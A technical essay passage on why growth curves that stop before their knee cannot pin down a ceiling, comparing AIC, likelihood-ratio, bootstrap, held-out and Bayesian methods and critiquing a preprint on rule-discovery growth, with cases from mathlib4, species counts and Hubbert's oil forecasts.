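The next table applies this to the saturating power law with k = 1, 30 points spaced evenly in log t over a tenfold range, and 10% noise. It shows the interval that noise-free readings would give, which is roughly the interval to expect in a typical case. Ceilings are multiples of the curve's level at the last observation.

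| Saturation ratio s | Share of the ceiling reached | True ceiling | 95% interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 11 | 2.1 to no upper limit |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 | 1.6 to no upper limit |
| 2 | 67% | 1.5 | 1.2 to 4.7 |

At s = 0.5, raising the trial ceiling to infinity lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.87, so a pure power law stays inside the interval. An analyst who trusts the formula can still use the lower limit to say that growth has at least another 60% to go. At s = 2, the series has passed the knee and the interval has an upper limit, but it is three times the true ceiling.

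Browning and Simpson found this one-sided result with simulated spheroids. They generated data from the Greenspan model, with the radius growing from 10 to about 320 micrometres, and fitted a logistic curve to the radius. With observations over 21 days and noise of 20 micrometres, profile likelihood gave upper and lower limits for both the growth rate and the ceiling. They then used 22 observations from the first five days, when the radius was still below 55 micrometres, and cut the noise to 2 micrometres. The interval for the growth rate was about as narrow as before, but they could conclude only that the ceiling was higher than the sizes already observed. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), also on tumour growth, gives the same case, a logistic curve fitted only to data from the exponential phase, as an example of a model that is not practically identifiable.

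Late data, in contrast, can determine the ceiling even when the formula is wrong. The logistic model, fitted to noise-free readings of the whole Greenspan curve, gave a final radius of 316 micrometres, very close to the true value, but overestimated the growth rate by 21%. A version of the Gompertz curve, another sigmoid, gave 317 micrometres and the correct growth rate. Like the Greenspan model, this version grows exponentially at first.

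Whether a parameter is identifiable also depends on the formula the analyst picks. Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models*, computed profile likelihoods for the regrowth of hard coral after a disturbance. The Gompertz model and the Richards model, which has an extra shape parameter, had identifiability problems, but the logistic model did not. Under the Gompertz model, the estimated time scale of regrowth was 625 days when they estimated the initial amount of coral from the data, and 1,429 days when they ignored the uncertainty in that amount. A well-defined profile under one formula can therefore result from that formula's restrictions as much as from the data.

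Using the right formula does not guarantee a well-defined profile either. Polansky, De Valpine and colleagues showed in *Likelihood ridges and multimodality in population growth rate models*, through theory and simulations, that the likelihood can have ridges even with the correct model and no observation error. These ridges correspond to the flat valley in the fitting error.

### AIC, BIC and the likelihood-ratio test

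Analysts often treat the question as a choice between two formulas, the pure power law and the saturating law. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for the extra parameter μ, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which is 3.4 for 30 data points and 6.9 for 1,000. The likelihood-ratio test treats the pure power law as the default and rejects it if the saturating law raises the log-likelihood enough.

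For an ordinary parameter, twice the increase in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom when the default is true and the sample is large. The 5% threshold is then 3.84, twice the 1.92 used for profile likelihood. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) checks the corresponding rule for two parameters on 1,000 simulated data sets. The parameters were the means of two normally distributed variables, and the 95% regions contained the true values 95.7% of the time with 10 observations and 94.8% with 1,000.

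A pure power law corresponds to μ = 0, which lies at the edge of the saturation parameter's allowed range. If growth follows a pure power law, noise makes the data bend slightly upward about half the time. The best allowed value of μ is then exactly zero, so both formulas fit equally well and the test statistic is zero. The rest of the time, the statistic follows the usual chi-square distribution. This mixture lowers the 5% threshold from the usual 3.84 to 2.71. An analyst who uses 3.84 has a false-alarm rate of 2.5% and misses more real ceilings.

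The table gives the chance that each method selects the saturating law. The assumptions are again 30 points, a tenfold range of t^k, 10% noise of known size and μ no lower than zero.

| s at the last observation | Ceiling, as a multiple of the last level | AIC | Likelihood ratio, threshold 2.71 | BIC | Likelihood ratio, threshold 3.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8% | 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
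| 0.1 | 11 | 14% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 26% | 19% | 14% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 46% | 37% | 30% | 26% |
| 1 | 2 | 71% | 62% | 55% | 50% |

When the ceiling is only three times the present level, AIC still selects the pure power law slightly more than half the time, and BIC does so 70% of the time. The methods differ mainly in how they balance missed ceilings against false alarms. None adds information about μ, and a stricter threshold makes the selection of a power law even less informative.

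If the pure power law has the lower AIC, the saturating form improved the fit by less than the two-point penalty. AIC estimates how well each formula would predict new data collected over the same range. The power law may well be the better choice for that purpose, even if it overshoots threefold when extended to ten times the range, as in the earlier example with s = 0.5. A lower BIC for the power law likewise means only that the improvement was less than BIC's larger penalty.

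When a likelihood-ratio test fails to reject the power law, a power law could plausibly have produced the data. Many saturating curves could have produced them too, and the profile likelihood shows which ones. If the profile interval for the ceiling runs from 1.6 times the present level to infinity, reporting only "no significant saturation" leaves out that a ceiling at twice the present level is still possible.

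AIC's selection of the saturating law is also weak evidence of a ceiling. In the table, AIC selects that law about three times as often when the ceiling is five times the present level as when there is no ceiling. A forecaster who initially thought these two cases equally likely should then put the odds at about three to one in favour of the ceiling. The odds would be lower if the noise were correlated or if the curve had bent for some other reason.

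### The residual bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the fit on artificial data. In the residual version, the analyst fits a curve, draws at random from the residuals, adds the draws to the fitted curve and fits the result again. The analyst repeats this a thousand times and uses the spread of the estimates as a measure of their uncertainty.

When a series stops before the knee, some refits return μ = 0, which means an infinite ceiling. With the same 30 points and 10% noise, about 9% of refits do this if the first fit finds the true value, s = 0.5. That is more than the 2.5% of refits that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval has no upper limit for the ceiling, which agrees with the profile likelihood. Software that discards these refits as failures would wrongly report a finite upper limit.

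Readers can also easily mistake the share of refits with a ceiling for the probability that a ceiling exists. Suppose that growth is a pure power law and noise pushes the first estimate of μ one standard error above zero. The bootstrap then generates all its artificial data from a curve with a ceiling, and about 84% of the refits also have one. Generating the data from a pure power-law fit instead estimates how often noise alone would produce an apparent ceiling as clear as the one in the real data.

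A bootstrap result of "no saturation" means that the interval for μ includes zero, given the fitted formula. The artificial data all come from that formula, so the interval doesn't account for the chance that the formula is wrong. Independent shuffling also removes the correlation between errors in running totals, which makes the interval too narrow.

### Held-out prediction

Testing each formula on later data seems to suit the forecaster's problem better. The analyst fits both formulas to the early part of the series, predicts the rest and prefers the one whose predictions are closer. But the held-back data end at the present, and a formula can predict better up to that point for reasons that don't apply beyond it.

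The series with s = 0.5 at its last observation, time T, has 21 points up to T/2 for fitting and nine later points for testing. At T, the pure power law has a typical error of about 15%, mostly because it ignores the ceiling. The saturating law is the true formula, but its typical error is more than 20% because the first 21 points determine μ so poorly that estimating it adds more error than it removes. The pure power law will therefore usually have the smaller test error, even though the true curve levels off at three times its value at T.

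With real data too, a model can predict well even when its parameters are poorly identified. *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* (2014) reports this for some models of tumour growth, because different parameter values can give the same curve over a limited time span. A very flexible model fit the data closely but was less useful for prediction.

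If the power law predicts the held-out data better, that therefore supports using it for forecasts of similar length. The test in the example covered a doubling of t, so it doesn't support a forecast to 10T, where a power law fitted to the whole series is wrong by a factor of three. If the saturating law predicts clearly and repeatedly better, that is better evidence of a slowdown, because it does so despite the extra error in μ. It still doesn't determine the ceiling, because the four curves that share a turning point would pass the same test up to that point.

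### Bayesian fits and the returned prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. Where the likelihood is flat, the posterior has the same shape as the prior. If a series stops before the knee, the likelihood rules out ceilings close to the present level but is nearly flat above them, so the posterior for the ceiling depends mostly on the prior.

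Warne, Baker and Simpson (2017), in *Optimal quantification of contact inhibition in cell populations*, modelled logistic growth in a culture of prostate cancer cells. They assumed that the growth rate and starting density were known and gave every ceiling up to some maximum the same prior probability. After a single measurement at 24 hours, a standard length for such experiments, the posterior for the ceiling was still relatively flat, with no well-defined peak. With the values they used, the culture would by then be at 39% of its ceiling. When they allowed for uncertainty in the starting density, the posterior was very wide even at 48 hours.

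If the experiment lasted less than the reciprocal of the growth rate, about 19 hours, doubling the number of readings had almost no effect on the uncertainty in the ceiling, but running the experiment for longer reduced it. For intermediate lengths, two well-timed readings could be as informative as four evenly spaced ones.

A prior can also make a fit look better than it is. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with L = 1 and a relative growth rate of 1, and took five readings before the turning point, with noise of 0.05. Their prior gave equal weight to all ceilings between 0 and 2, so its mean was already the true ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of L was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They present this as evidence that knowing the growth rate improves the estimate of the ceiling.

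However, the true ceiling was also the mean of the prior, and the five readings barely constrain it. Even with the growth rate known, fitting a pure exponential to the noise-free values raises the sum of squared errors by only 0.2 times the noise variance, far below the 3.84 needed to exclude it. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 0.5 raises it by 0.3. The estimate of 1.04 therefore depends mostly on where the prior ended. If the prior had extended to 10 instead of 2, the average estimate with a known growth rate would have been about 5.

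No choice of prior is neutral here, because a prior that is flat in one parameter is not flat in another. Suppose an analyst is sure that the ceiling is between 2 and 100 times the present level but claims to know nothing else about it. A uniform prior on the ceiling gives a 91% chance that it is more than 11 times the present level, while a uniform prior on s over the corresponding range gives a 9% chance. Without informative data, the posteriors will differ by about as much.

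The same sensitivity affects the Bayes factor, which compares the likelihoods of the two formulas averaged over their priors. Widening the prior on μ to include large values that fit badly lowers the average for the saturating law, which favours the pure power law although the data are unchanged. A Bayes factor in favour of "no saturation" is therefore evidence against the particular range of ceilings in the prior, and may leave a more distant ceiling as likely as before. Refitting with several priors reveals the problem, since a posterior that changes with each prior contains little information from the data.

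## An experiment with automated rule discovery

In a preprint of May 2026, Rovai fitted both growth laws to the output of programs that discover rewrite rules. A rewrite rule lets one expression replace another, such as x for x + 0. The programs accumulated rules in three small domains (arithmetic, Boolean logic and list processing). Rovai did 592 short runs of 30 rounds, or epochs, and five runs of 500 epochs, all five on lists. This is one author's work on toy systems, and Rovai calls it "toy but intriguing". It is useful here because Rovai applied AIC, a bootstrap and a held-out test to the curves from the five long runs, and the three results conflict.

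### How the programs find rules

Programs that infer rewrite rules generally enumerate expressions, pick out pairs that look equal, then verify the pairs and remove redundant ones, according to *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (Pal, Saiki and colleagues, 2026). Rovai names Ruler, introduced in *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (2021), as the ancestor of the test programs.

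In each epoch of Rovai's experiment, a generator proposes a batch of expressions, and some generators build them from pieces of rules accepted earlier. The program simplifies each expression with the rules it already has and groups those that reduce to the same form. In each group, it pairs the longest expression with the shortest and checks that the two give the same result. It uses 12 random inputs for this check in arithmetic and lists, and all eight combinations of truth values in Boolean logic. It then replaces the variables with placeholders to make a general rule. A filter accepts either every rule or only those it classes as novel. At the end of the epoch, the program records N, the number of rules so far.

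N is not quite a count of discoveries. If the software follows the printed pseudocode, two expressions land in the same group because the existing rules already reduce them to the same form. The existing rules therefore already prove the two equal, and the new rule is only a shortcut. Ruler, as Pal and colleagues describe it, instead adds a rule only if the rules kept so far cannot derive it within a set number of steps. That would give a different growth curve, probably one that bends sooner. Developers of these tools also tend to want small rule sets, and Pal and colleagues judge theirs partly by how many handwritten rules it can derive. So N could level off while the range of what the rules can prove keeps growing.

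### The growth equation and its surrogate

Rovai explains the expected slowdown with this equation:

dN/dt = K·N^k·e^(−μN).

The factor N^k represents compounding, since a larger rule set gives the generator more pieces to combine. The exponential factor represents exhaustion. Rovai assumes that each rule covers the same fraction μ of the possible candidates, independently of the other rules. The probability that none of the N rules covers a random candidate is then (1 − μ)^N, which is close to e^(−μN) when μ is small. Rovai calls the model heuristic because real rules overlap and the generators do not sample candidates evenly.

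The equation has no simple general solution, so Rovai fitted a surrogate, the saturating power law a·t^k / (1 + μ·t^k). The letters k and μ appear in both formulas with different meanings. In the growth equation, μ multiplies a number of rules. In the surrogate, it multiplies a power of time. Writing p and c for the growth equation's constants keeps them apart:

dN/dt = K·N^p·e^(−cN).

The letters k and μ can then keep their usual meanings.

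### What the fits gave

On the short runs, the saturation parameter could not be distinguished from noise. Rovai discarded fits with |k| above 5 or |μ| above 0.1 as unstable and reported the mean and standard deviation of the rest. The last column of the table gives the saturation ratio at epoch 30 for μ one standard deviation below and above its mean, using the mean k.

| Domain | Fits kept | k | μ | Saturation ratio at epoch 30 |
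|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54 (75%) | 0.92 ± 0.26 | −0.006 ± 0.022 | −0.64 to 0.37 |
| Boolean | 64 (89%) | 0.88 ± 0.20 | −0.009 ± 0.017 | −0.52 to 0.16 |
| List | 91 (63%) | 0.95 ± 0.36 | 0.009 ± 0.044 | −0.89 to 1.34 |

A list run within one standard deviation of the mean could be past its knee or growing faster than any power law. The discarding rule also removes some of the most informative runs. With k = 0.95, any μ above 0.1 puts the knee before epoch 12, so a run that levelled off early and clearly would count as unstable.

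Rovai describes the μ values as statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is right for a single run but less clear for the averages, because the ± figures measure the spread between runs. If the 64 Boolean runs are independent, the standard error of their mean is 0.017/√64, or about 0.002, and the mean is four standard errors below zero. The Boolean curves seem to bend slightly upwards on average, which a ceiling cannot explain.

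A pure power law did not describe the short runs especially well either. Rovai compared four formulas on 213 short runs, none of which was the saturating law. By AIC, a stretched exponential (an exponential of a power of t) was the best of the four in 49% of runs, a straight line in 22%, the power law in 16% and a log-normal curve in 13%. In the runs set up to encourage compounding, the power law was best in 43%.

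The five long runs gave these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| AIC, first 100 epochs or fewer | mixed |
| AIC, 200 epochs or more | saturating law, 5 of 5 |
| Bootstrap intervals for k and μ | narrow in four runs; μ negative in the fifth |
| Fit to the first 100 epochs, forecast of the next 400 | pure power law, 5 of 5 |

Rovai concludes that the runs are consistent with the saturating law but do not confirm it, and that they stop before saturation. To strengthen the study, the preprint recommends a held-out test of exactly this design, with 100 of 500 epochs used for fitting. Rovai describes this as the cleanest way to tell the saturating model from a fitting artifact, but the saturating law lost that test in every run.

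A comparison with Popper, an independently written program that learns logical rules from examples, covered only six tasks and used a rough measure of growth. The two series that did not come from toy systems were taken from libraries of formal mathematics. A saturating power law fit one of them better, and a pure power law fit the other better.

### Can other runs supply the exponent?

Knowing k in advance makes μ much easier to estimate, so it would help to be able to predict a program's exponent from its settings. Rovai trained a regression on the generator, the filter, the batch size and the maximum depth of the expressions. Within a domain, it predicted the pure power-law exponent, b, quite well, with a cross-validated R² of about 0.82. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

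The same method scored about −0.84 when trained on arithmetic and Boolean runs and tested on lists, so its squared errors were about 1.84 times as large as those from guessing the list average. An exponent taken from another domain would make predictions worse.

Rovai infers that both b and μ depend on the domain and differ by roughly an order of magnitude. The evidence on transfer supports this for b, but cannot support it for μ on the short runs, where none of the three distributions is clearly above zero.

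The novelty filter sped up growth in arithmetic and Boolean logic and suppressed it in lists. Rovai attributes this to greater coverage per rule in the first two domains, which supposedly makes them saturate slowly. This contradicts the growth equation, in which greater coverage makes growth saturate faster.

### The knee is measured in epochs, not rules

The paper's formulas allow several further checks that Rovai did not report. The simplest concerns the position of the knee. The fitted μ comes from the surrogate, whose knee is at t = μ^(−1/k). The reported ranges of k and μ put that knee between about 1,300 and 15,000 epochs, but the runs lasted only 500. The preprint instead places the knee at N ≈ 1/μ ≈ 1,000 rules. That formula would suit the growth equation, where exhaustion has reduced the discovery rate by a factor of e when N = 1/c.

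Converting the fitted μ into a number of rules also requires the discovery rate. In the simplest case, where p = 0 and k = 1, the two formulas bend equally at first if μ = cK/2. With μ = 0.001, 1/c is 500 rules for a program that initially finds one rule per epoch and 2,500 for one that initially finds five.

The distance to the knee also affects how to interpret the held-out test. If μ is about 0.001, k is about 0.96 for a knee at 1,300 epochs and 0.72 for one at 15,000. At epoch 100, where the fitting stopped, the saturation ratio is only 0.08 for the nearer knee and 0.03 for the farther one. At epoch 500, the ratios are 0.40 and 0.09.

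As in the earlier held-out example with s = 0.5, the pure power law is hard to beat at ratios this small, even when the saturating law is true. A power law fitted to noise-free values from the first 100 epochs would overshoot by about 27% at epoch 500 in the first case and 5% in the second. To do better, the saturating fit would have to estimate the ratio with an error no larger than roughly the ratio itself (0.08 in the first case, 0.03 in the second), from a window in which even AIC gave mixed results.

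So the saturating law's five defeats are weak evidence against a ceiling, though they remove the best evidence the study could have offered for one. Refitting on the first 200 or 300 epochs would be a fairer test, since by then the saturating law already had the lower AIC in all five runs.

### Why the exponents are below 1

While N is small enough for exhaustion not to matter, the growth equation reduces to dN/dt = K·N^p. For p below 1, its solution approaches a power law in time with exponent

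b = 1/(1 − p).

If p is between 0 and 1, as compounding requires, b must be greater than 1. Rovai reports mean exponents between 0.36 and 0.78. Taken literally, they imply values of p between −1.8 and −0.3, which would mean that every rule found makes the next one harder to find, even before exhaustion.

Saturation could produce the same exponents without a negative p. Set p = 0, so that there is no compounding, and start from N = 0. The growth equation then has an exact solution:

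N = (1/c)·ln(1 + cKt).

On log-log axes, the slope of this curve is x / ((1 + x)·ln(1 + x)), where x = cKt. The slope starts at 1 and falls steadily.

| x = cKt | N, as a multiple of 1/c | Slope on log-log axes | Discovery rate, as a share of the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 91% |
| 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 59% |
| 1.07 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 48% |
| 12 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 8% |

When the discovery rate on this curve has fallen by half, the slope is 0.71, which looks like an ordinary power law with a low exponent. The range of exponents that Rovai reports would correspond to programs that have lost between 41% and 92% of their initial rate. A fit to a whole run averages in earlier, steeper parts of the curve, so a run with one of these fitted exponents would have lost even more of its initial rate by the end.

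Word counts show a similar drift. In *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016), the modelled exponent of vocabulary growth in the English data for 2000 fell as the text grew, approaching zero as the text length increased without limit.

But a low exponent could also arise because the recorded N includes the rules each program starts with. If a program starts with ten rules and adds exactly one per epoch, its growth is linear and doesn't saturate, but a straight line fitted to log N against log t over 30 epochs has a slope of only 0.43.

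Exhaustion flattens the log-log curve over time, which pushes μ above zero, while a head start steepens it and pushes μ below zero. The slightly negative average μ in the Boolean runs therefore fits a head start better, and the positive average in the list runs, about two standard errors above zero, fits exhaustion better. Subtracting the initial rules before fitting would remove the ambiguity.

The exponents from the two formulas also disagree more than they should. If μ is close to zero, the surrogate is nearly a pure power law and its k should be close to b, but k averages 0.88 to 0.95, above the whole range of mean b. The discarded fits may explain some of this gap, and the fitting method may explain more. Rovai fitted the power law as a straight line through the logarithms, but fitted the saturating law to the counts themselves by nonlinear least squares. The first method gives the small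 early counts much more influence.

That difference also matters for AIC, which compares two formulas fairly only if both are at their best fit under the same assumption about errors. If Rovai scored the fits on the original counts, the power law was at a disadvantage, because its constants had been chosen to minimise error in the logarithms. If the nonlinear fits also used logarithms, there was no such disadvantage, but the implementation notes don't specify whether they did.

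### A growth equation with no ceiling

The surrogate levels off at a/μ, but the growth equation never does, because e^(−cN) never reaches zero. When p = 0 and t is large, each tenfold increase in t adds about 2.3/c rules.

The two formulas nevertheless stay close for a long time. With p = 0 and μ set to cK/2 so that the early bends match, the surrogate has a ceiling of 2/c. At the surrogate's knee, the growth equation is only 10% higher. It passes the surrogate's ceiling at about 3.2 times the knee time, and at a hundred times the knee time it is 2.7 times the surrogate's height. Fitting the surrogate to data generated by Rovai's growth equation would therefore produce a ceiling that the equation does not have.

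Software engineers have used the same equation for decades to count bugs. The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of failures already experienced, which is the growth equation with p = 0. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) gives the expected number of failures by time τ as (1/θ)·ln(λ₀θτ + 1), which is the logarithmic solution above with θ for c and λ₀ for K. Wagner and Fischer (2016) note in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* that software following this model will fail infinitely many times if it runs forever. They compare it with models that have a finite number of faults, and therefore a ceiling on the curve.

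Wagner and Fischer derive unlimited growth differently, by dropping the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. In their model, each fault is d times as likely to show up as the one before, where d is a constant that was between 0.92 and 0.96 in past projects at Siemens. Common faults appear first and rarer ones keep turning up. For large t, their formula implies that each tenfold increase in use reveals another 28 to 56 faults, depending on d. Rules may well behave like this, since a short general rule is easier to find than a long special one. In that case, a logarithmic curve would not be evidence of how much of the candidate space each rule covers.

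The number of distinct Chinese characters in a text has a ceiling because the stock of characters is limited. According to *Scaling Laws in Human Language* (2012), this number grows linearly with the length of the text at first, then logarithmically, and finally saturates. The logarithmic solution describes the first two stages but not the third.

Rovai's stock of programs is also finite, though enormous, because a maximum depth limits how deeply expressions can be nested. Pal and colleagues use a small arithmetic grammar with six basic symbols, two operations that take one expression and four that take two. It allows 162 expressions up to depth 1, about 105,000 up to depth 2 and some 44 billion up to depth 3. A ceiling exists for any fixed depth, but knowing this does not help forecast the next few thousand epochs.

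Ecologists choose between these formulas when they estimate how many species live in an area. In *Estimating species accumulation functions using birth processes*, Díaz-Francés and Lindsey compare several models, including a logarithmic one with no ceiling and the Clench model, αt/(1 + βt), which is the saturating power law with k = 1. They also make a point that applies to Rovai's equation. When the rate at which species arrive falls exponentially with the number already recorded, the logarithmic formula solves the smooth, deterministic version of the process. If species arrive at random, the expected total follows a much more complicated formula.

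The biologists favoured the logarithmic model for butterflies collected in Peru because the list was far from complete. The models with a ceiling either failed to converge or gave very high ceilings, as expected before the curve levels off.

### Narrow intervals and failed forecasts

In four of the five long runs, the bootstrap gave narrow intervals for k and μ. If those intervals fairly reflected how well 500 epochs determine the parameters, one might expect forecasts from the first 100 epochs to be somewhat better than they were. The discrepancy is partly due to the different windows. The rest is probably because N is a running total, so its successive values share errors, which makes the intervals too narrow.

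*Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models* (Lambert, Lei and colleagues, 2022) derives the size of the effect for a simpler case, in which a constant is measured repeatedly and each error carries over a fraction ρ of the previous error. Assuming independent errors understates the variance of the estimate by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 19, so the interval should be 4.4 times as wide, and at ρ = 0.99 it should be 14 times as wide.

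Running totals don't follow this pattern exactly, because their errors accumulate without fading. The formula still gives a rough size for the correlation, which would be above 0.99 for neighbouring epochs late in a long run. Lambert and colleagues add that fitting the wrong formula also leaves correlated residuals, even with perfect measurements, as when a logistic curve is fitted to Gompertz growth. The surrogate would also leave correlated residuals if it were fitted to a curve that really follows the growth equation.

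Rule discovery has a further source of error because accepted rules feed the generators that reuse old pieces, so a good early batch can change how fast the program finds rules later. King and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in epidemics. Fitting a deterministic curve treats every discrepancy as measurement error, so uncertainty grows much too slowly as the forecast extends further ahead. They recommend simulating the fitted process many times, including its randomness, and comparing the results with the data. For Ebola in Guinea and Liberia, this showed that week-to-week case counts were far more strongly correlated than in the simulations.

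Correlation also weakens the evidence from the five AIC wins. When the noise level is estimated from the residuals, a third parameter lowers the AIC of a 30-point series if it removes more than 6.4% of the squared error. The threshold falls to 1% with 200 points and 0.4% with 500. Any smooth extra term is likely to remove more than that from residuals that drift. The negative μ in one bootstrapped run is consistent with this explanation. If that fit used the same data as the AIC comparison, the saturating law's fitted curve bends upwards in one of its five wins.

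Bat records from a research station in southern Mexico show how much the treatment of errors can matter. Biologists recorded 50 species over 49 nights. Díaz-Francés and Lindsey fitted the running species total with two formulas that have a ceiling, the Clench model and an exponential rise to a maximum. They scored the fits by a penalised negative log-likelihood, which is half the usual AIC.

| Treatment of errors in the running total | Score, exponential approach | Score, Clench | Estimated species, exponential approach | Estimated species, Clench |
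|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 114.3 | 122.2 | 54.5 | 83.0 |
| Correlated | 82.2 | 83.3 | 50.8 | 83.9 |

Allowing for correlation improved both scores by more than 30 points and shrank the gap between the formulas from 7.9 to 1.1, which turned an apparently clear choice into a close one. The two ceilings still differed by 33 species. Modelling the new species recorded each night instead, with a multinomial distribution, gave scores of 63.2 and 63.1 and ceilings of 51.4 and 50.0.

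In the butterfly data, changing the error model even reversed the ranking. The Clench model scored better than the logarithmic model (lower is better) on running totals with independent errors, 59.7 to 114.4, and on counts of new species with Poisson errors, 64.7 to 74.1. With multinomial errors on the same counts, the logarithmic model scored better, 52.1 to 153.5.

Rovai could make the equivalent change with the existing data by fitting the number of new rules in each epoch. Longer runs in the other two domains would be harder to get. In arithmetic, simplifying expressions took up to ten seconds per epoch once there were more than 500 rules, which is why all five long runs use lists and one family of settings.

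Measuring coverage directly would avoid the curve fit. Rovai outlines how to calculate it from the grammar, by counting the candidates each accepted rule matches and checking how much the rules overlap, but does not do the calculation. Those counts would provide an estimate of c before the curve reaches its knee, and they would test the assumption that every rule covers an equal share.

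## Growth records whose sequel is known

Besides the rule-discovery runs, Rovai tested the two growth laws on two libraries of formal mathematics, in which a computer checks every proof. Volunteers and researchers have added to both for years, so one can fit the early part of each record and compare the forecast with what came next. Mathlib4 is the library for the proof assistant Lean 4. Mathematical Components, or mathcomp, is written for an older one, Coq, now called Rocq.

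The mathlib4 record covers the 60 months from May 2021 to April 2026. Rovai fitted both laws to the first 30 months and forecast the other 30, once for commits (saved changes of any kind) and once for newly added files, which track new mathematics more closely. The mathcomp record covers 129 months of commits. The table gives RMS errors over the forecast months.

| Record | Total at the end | Forecast error, power law | Forecast error, saturating law |
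|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib4, commits | 56,954 | 79,261 | 15,821 |
| mathlib4, new files | 9,762 | 23,896 | 3,279 |
| mathcomp, commits | 3,083 | 471 | 31,704 |

The power law's errors on mathlib4 were five and seven times as large as the saturating law's, but on mathcomp the saturating law's error was 67 times as large as the power law's. Even the saturating law's better mathlib4 forecast was poor, with a typical error of about a third of the final number of files. The power law's error was more than twice the final number, so it must have overshot by a huge amount, since a forecast of zero files would never have missed by more than the final number, 9,762.

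The saturating fit to all 60 months of file counts failed, with an R² of 0.023 against 0.974 for the power law, and its exponent rose towards 99. Since the power law is a special case of the saturating law, a proper fit cannot be so much worse. Rovai attributes this to the fitting software stopping at a poor local solution, which is almost certainly right. The reported AIC of 979, against 759 for the power law, is therefore meaningless, since a successful fit would have scored about 761 at worst. It is impossible to tell from these numbers whether the full file record favours a ceiling.

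The mathcomp result is also odd. On the full record, the saturating law's AIC is 1084.8 and the power law's is 1082.8. The difference of 2.0 is exactly the penalty for an extra parameter, so μ, estimated at about −0.00001, did not improve the fit. The saturating law's forecast error of 31,704 is ten times the number of commits the library has ever had, and a curve that levelled off too early could not miss by that much. The fit to the early data probably gave a negative μ, which shrinks the denominator towards zero and makes the formula go to infinity at a finite date. If Rovai had required μ to be zero or more, the saturating fit would probably have collapsed into a power law, with a similar forecast error. The mathcomp record shows no sign of a ceiling, but the factor of 67 mostly results from allowing a negative μ.

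### The move to Lean 4

Rovai suggests that the two libraries are at different stages, with mathlib4 past its fastest growth and mathcomp still growing steadily. A simpler explanation for mathlib4 is the end of the port, a one-off job in which contributors spent part of the period translating an earlier version of the library from Lean 3. In a discussion of the graphs in *Plots of mathlib4 and lean4 lines of code over time* (Mennicken, 2024), someone asked why growth had slowed around the start of July 2023, and a contributor replied that the port had ended.

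The project declared the port complete on 16 July 2023, in month 27 of Rovai's record. The 30-month fitting window therefore contains both the burst of translated files and the first three months of the slowdown after it. A power law fitted to the burst extends that growth indefinitely, whereas the saturating law has a parameter that lets it bend and could fit the slowdown. Its better performance shows that translation stopped when there was nothing left to translate. This is a kind of saturation, but not the exhaustion of discoverable mathematics that Rovai's growth equation describes.

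Growth since the port doesn't seem to be levelling off. Mennicken redrew the graph from the port's completion onwards and remarked that size and complexity did not seem to be slowing the library down. By Rovai's figures, the library had about 1 million lines of code during the port, and two years later Baanen, Ballard and colleagues counted 1.9 million (*Growing Mathlib*, 2025). Lau found 6,665 files in July 2025 by one method of counting (*7000 files*, 2025), and *The Network Structure of Mathlib 4* gives 7,563 modules for February 2026. If the two counts are comparable, the library was adding nearly 130 files a month.

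File counts can also mislead, because splitting a large file adds a file without adding a theorem. A contributor to the discussion begun by Yin (2024), in *Milestone*, said that mathlib4 took 18 months to process as many proposed changes as its predecessor had in three years, not counting the port. Another replied that many of the changes were maintenance, such as splitting large files. Rovai's total also includes files that maintainers later renamed or removed, which probably explains why it exceeds the number of modules in the library.

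A different limit may apply now, because reviewers must approve every contribution. Baanen and colleagues describe the effort needed to keep the review process working as contributions arrive in large numbers. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman reports a growing queue of proposed changes, due partly to AI coding tools, and limited reviewer time to handle them. A shortage of reviewers limits how much can be added each month but doesn't limit the library's total size. If a library grows in a burst and then by the same amount every month, its curve bends on log-log axes much as a saturating curve does, even though it has no ceiling.

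One split of the data cannot separate these explanations. The 30 forecast months are little more than a single test, because the totals are cumulative and a wrong slope makes every month's forecast wrong. The result also depends on where the split falls. If the fit had stopped at month 24, in April 2023, the port would still have been running and the fitted data would have shown no slowdown. A better test would drop everything before August 2023, leaving 33 months, and refit both laws at several successive dates.

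### Oil and the Hubbert curve

Oil has the longest record of forecast ceilings. The total extracted from an exhaustible resource must level off, and annual output must rise, peak and fall. If the total follows a logistic curve, annual output peaks when half of the eventual total has been extracted.

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, based his ceiling on total United States oil production on a geologist's estimate rather than a curve fit. He started with the estimate of 110 billion barrels on land, raised it to 130 billion in view of recent production, and added 20 billion offshore. He then drew a production curve by hand so that the area under it came to 150 billion barrels, and it peaked around 1965. With his generous alternative of 200 billion barrels, the peak moved only to about 1970.

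The dates move so little because the country was already well on the way to half of either total. By the end of 1955 it had produced 52.5 billion barrels, 2.42 billion of them in the last year. A logistic curve matched to those two numbers gives the following peaks:

| Assumed ceiling, billion barrels | Peak year | Peak output, billion barrels a year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1972 | 3.1 |
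| 300 | 1983 | 4.2 |
| 600 | 2002 | 7.6 |

The third row is a real case. In 1956, the US Department of the Interior thought 300 billion barrels was a reasonable figure (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*).

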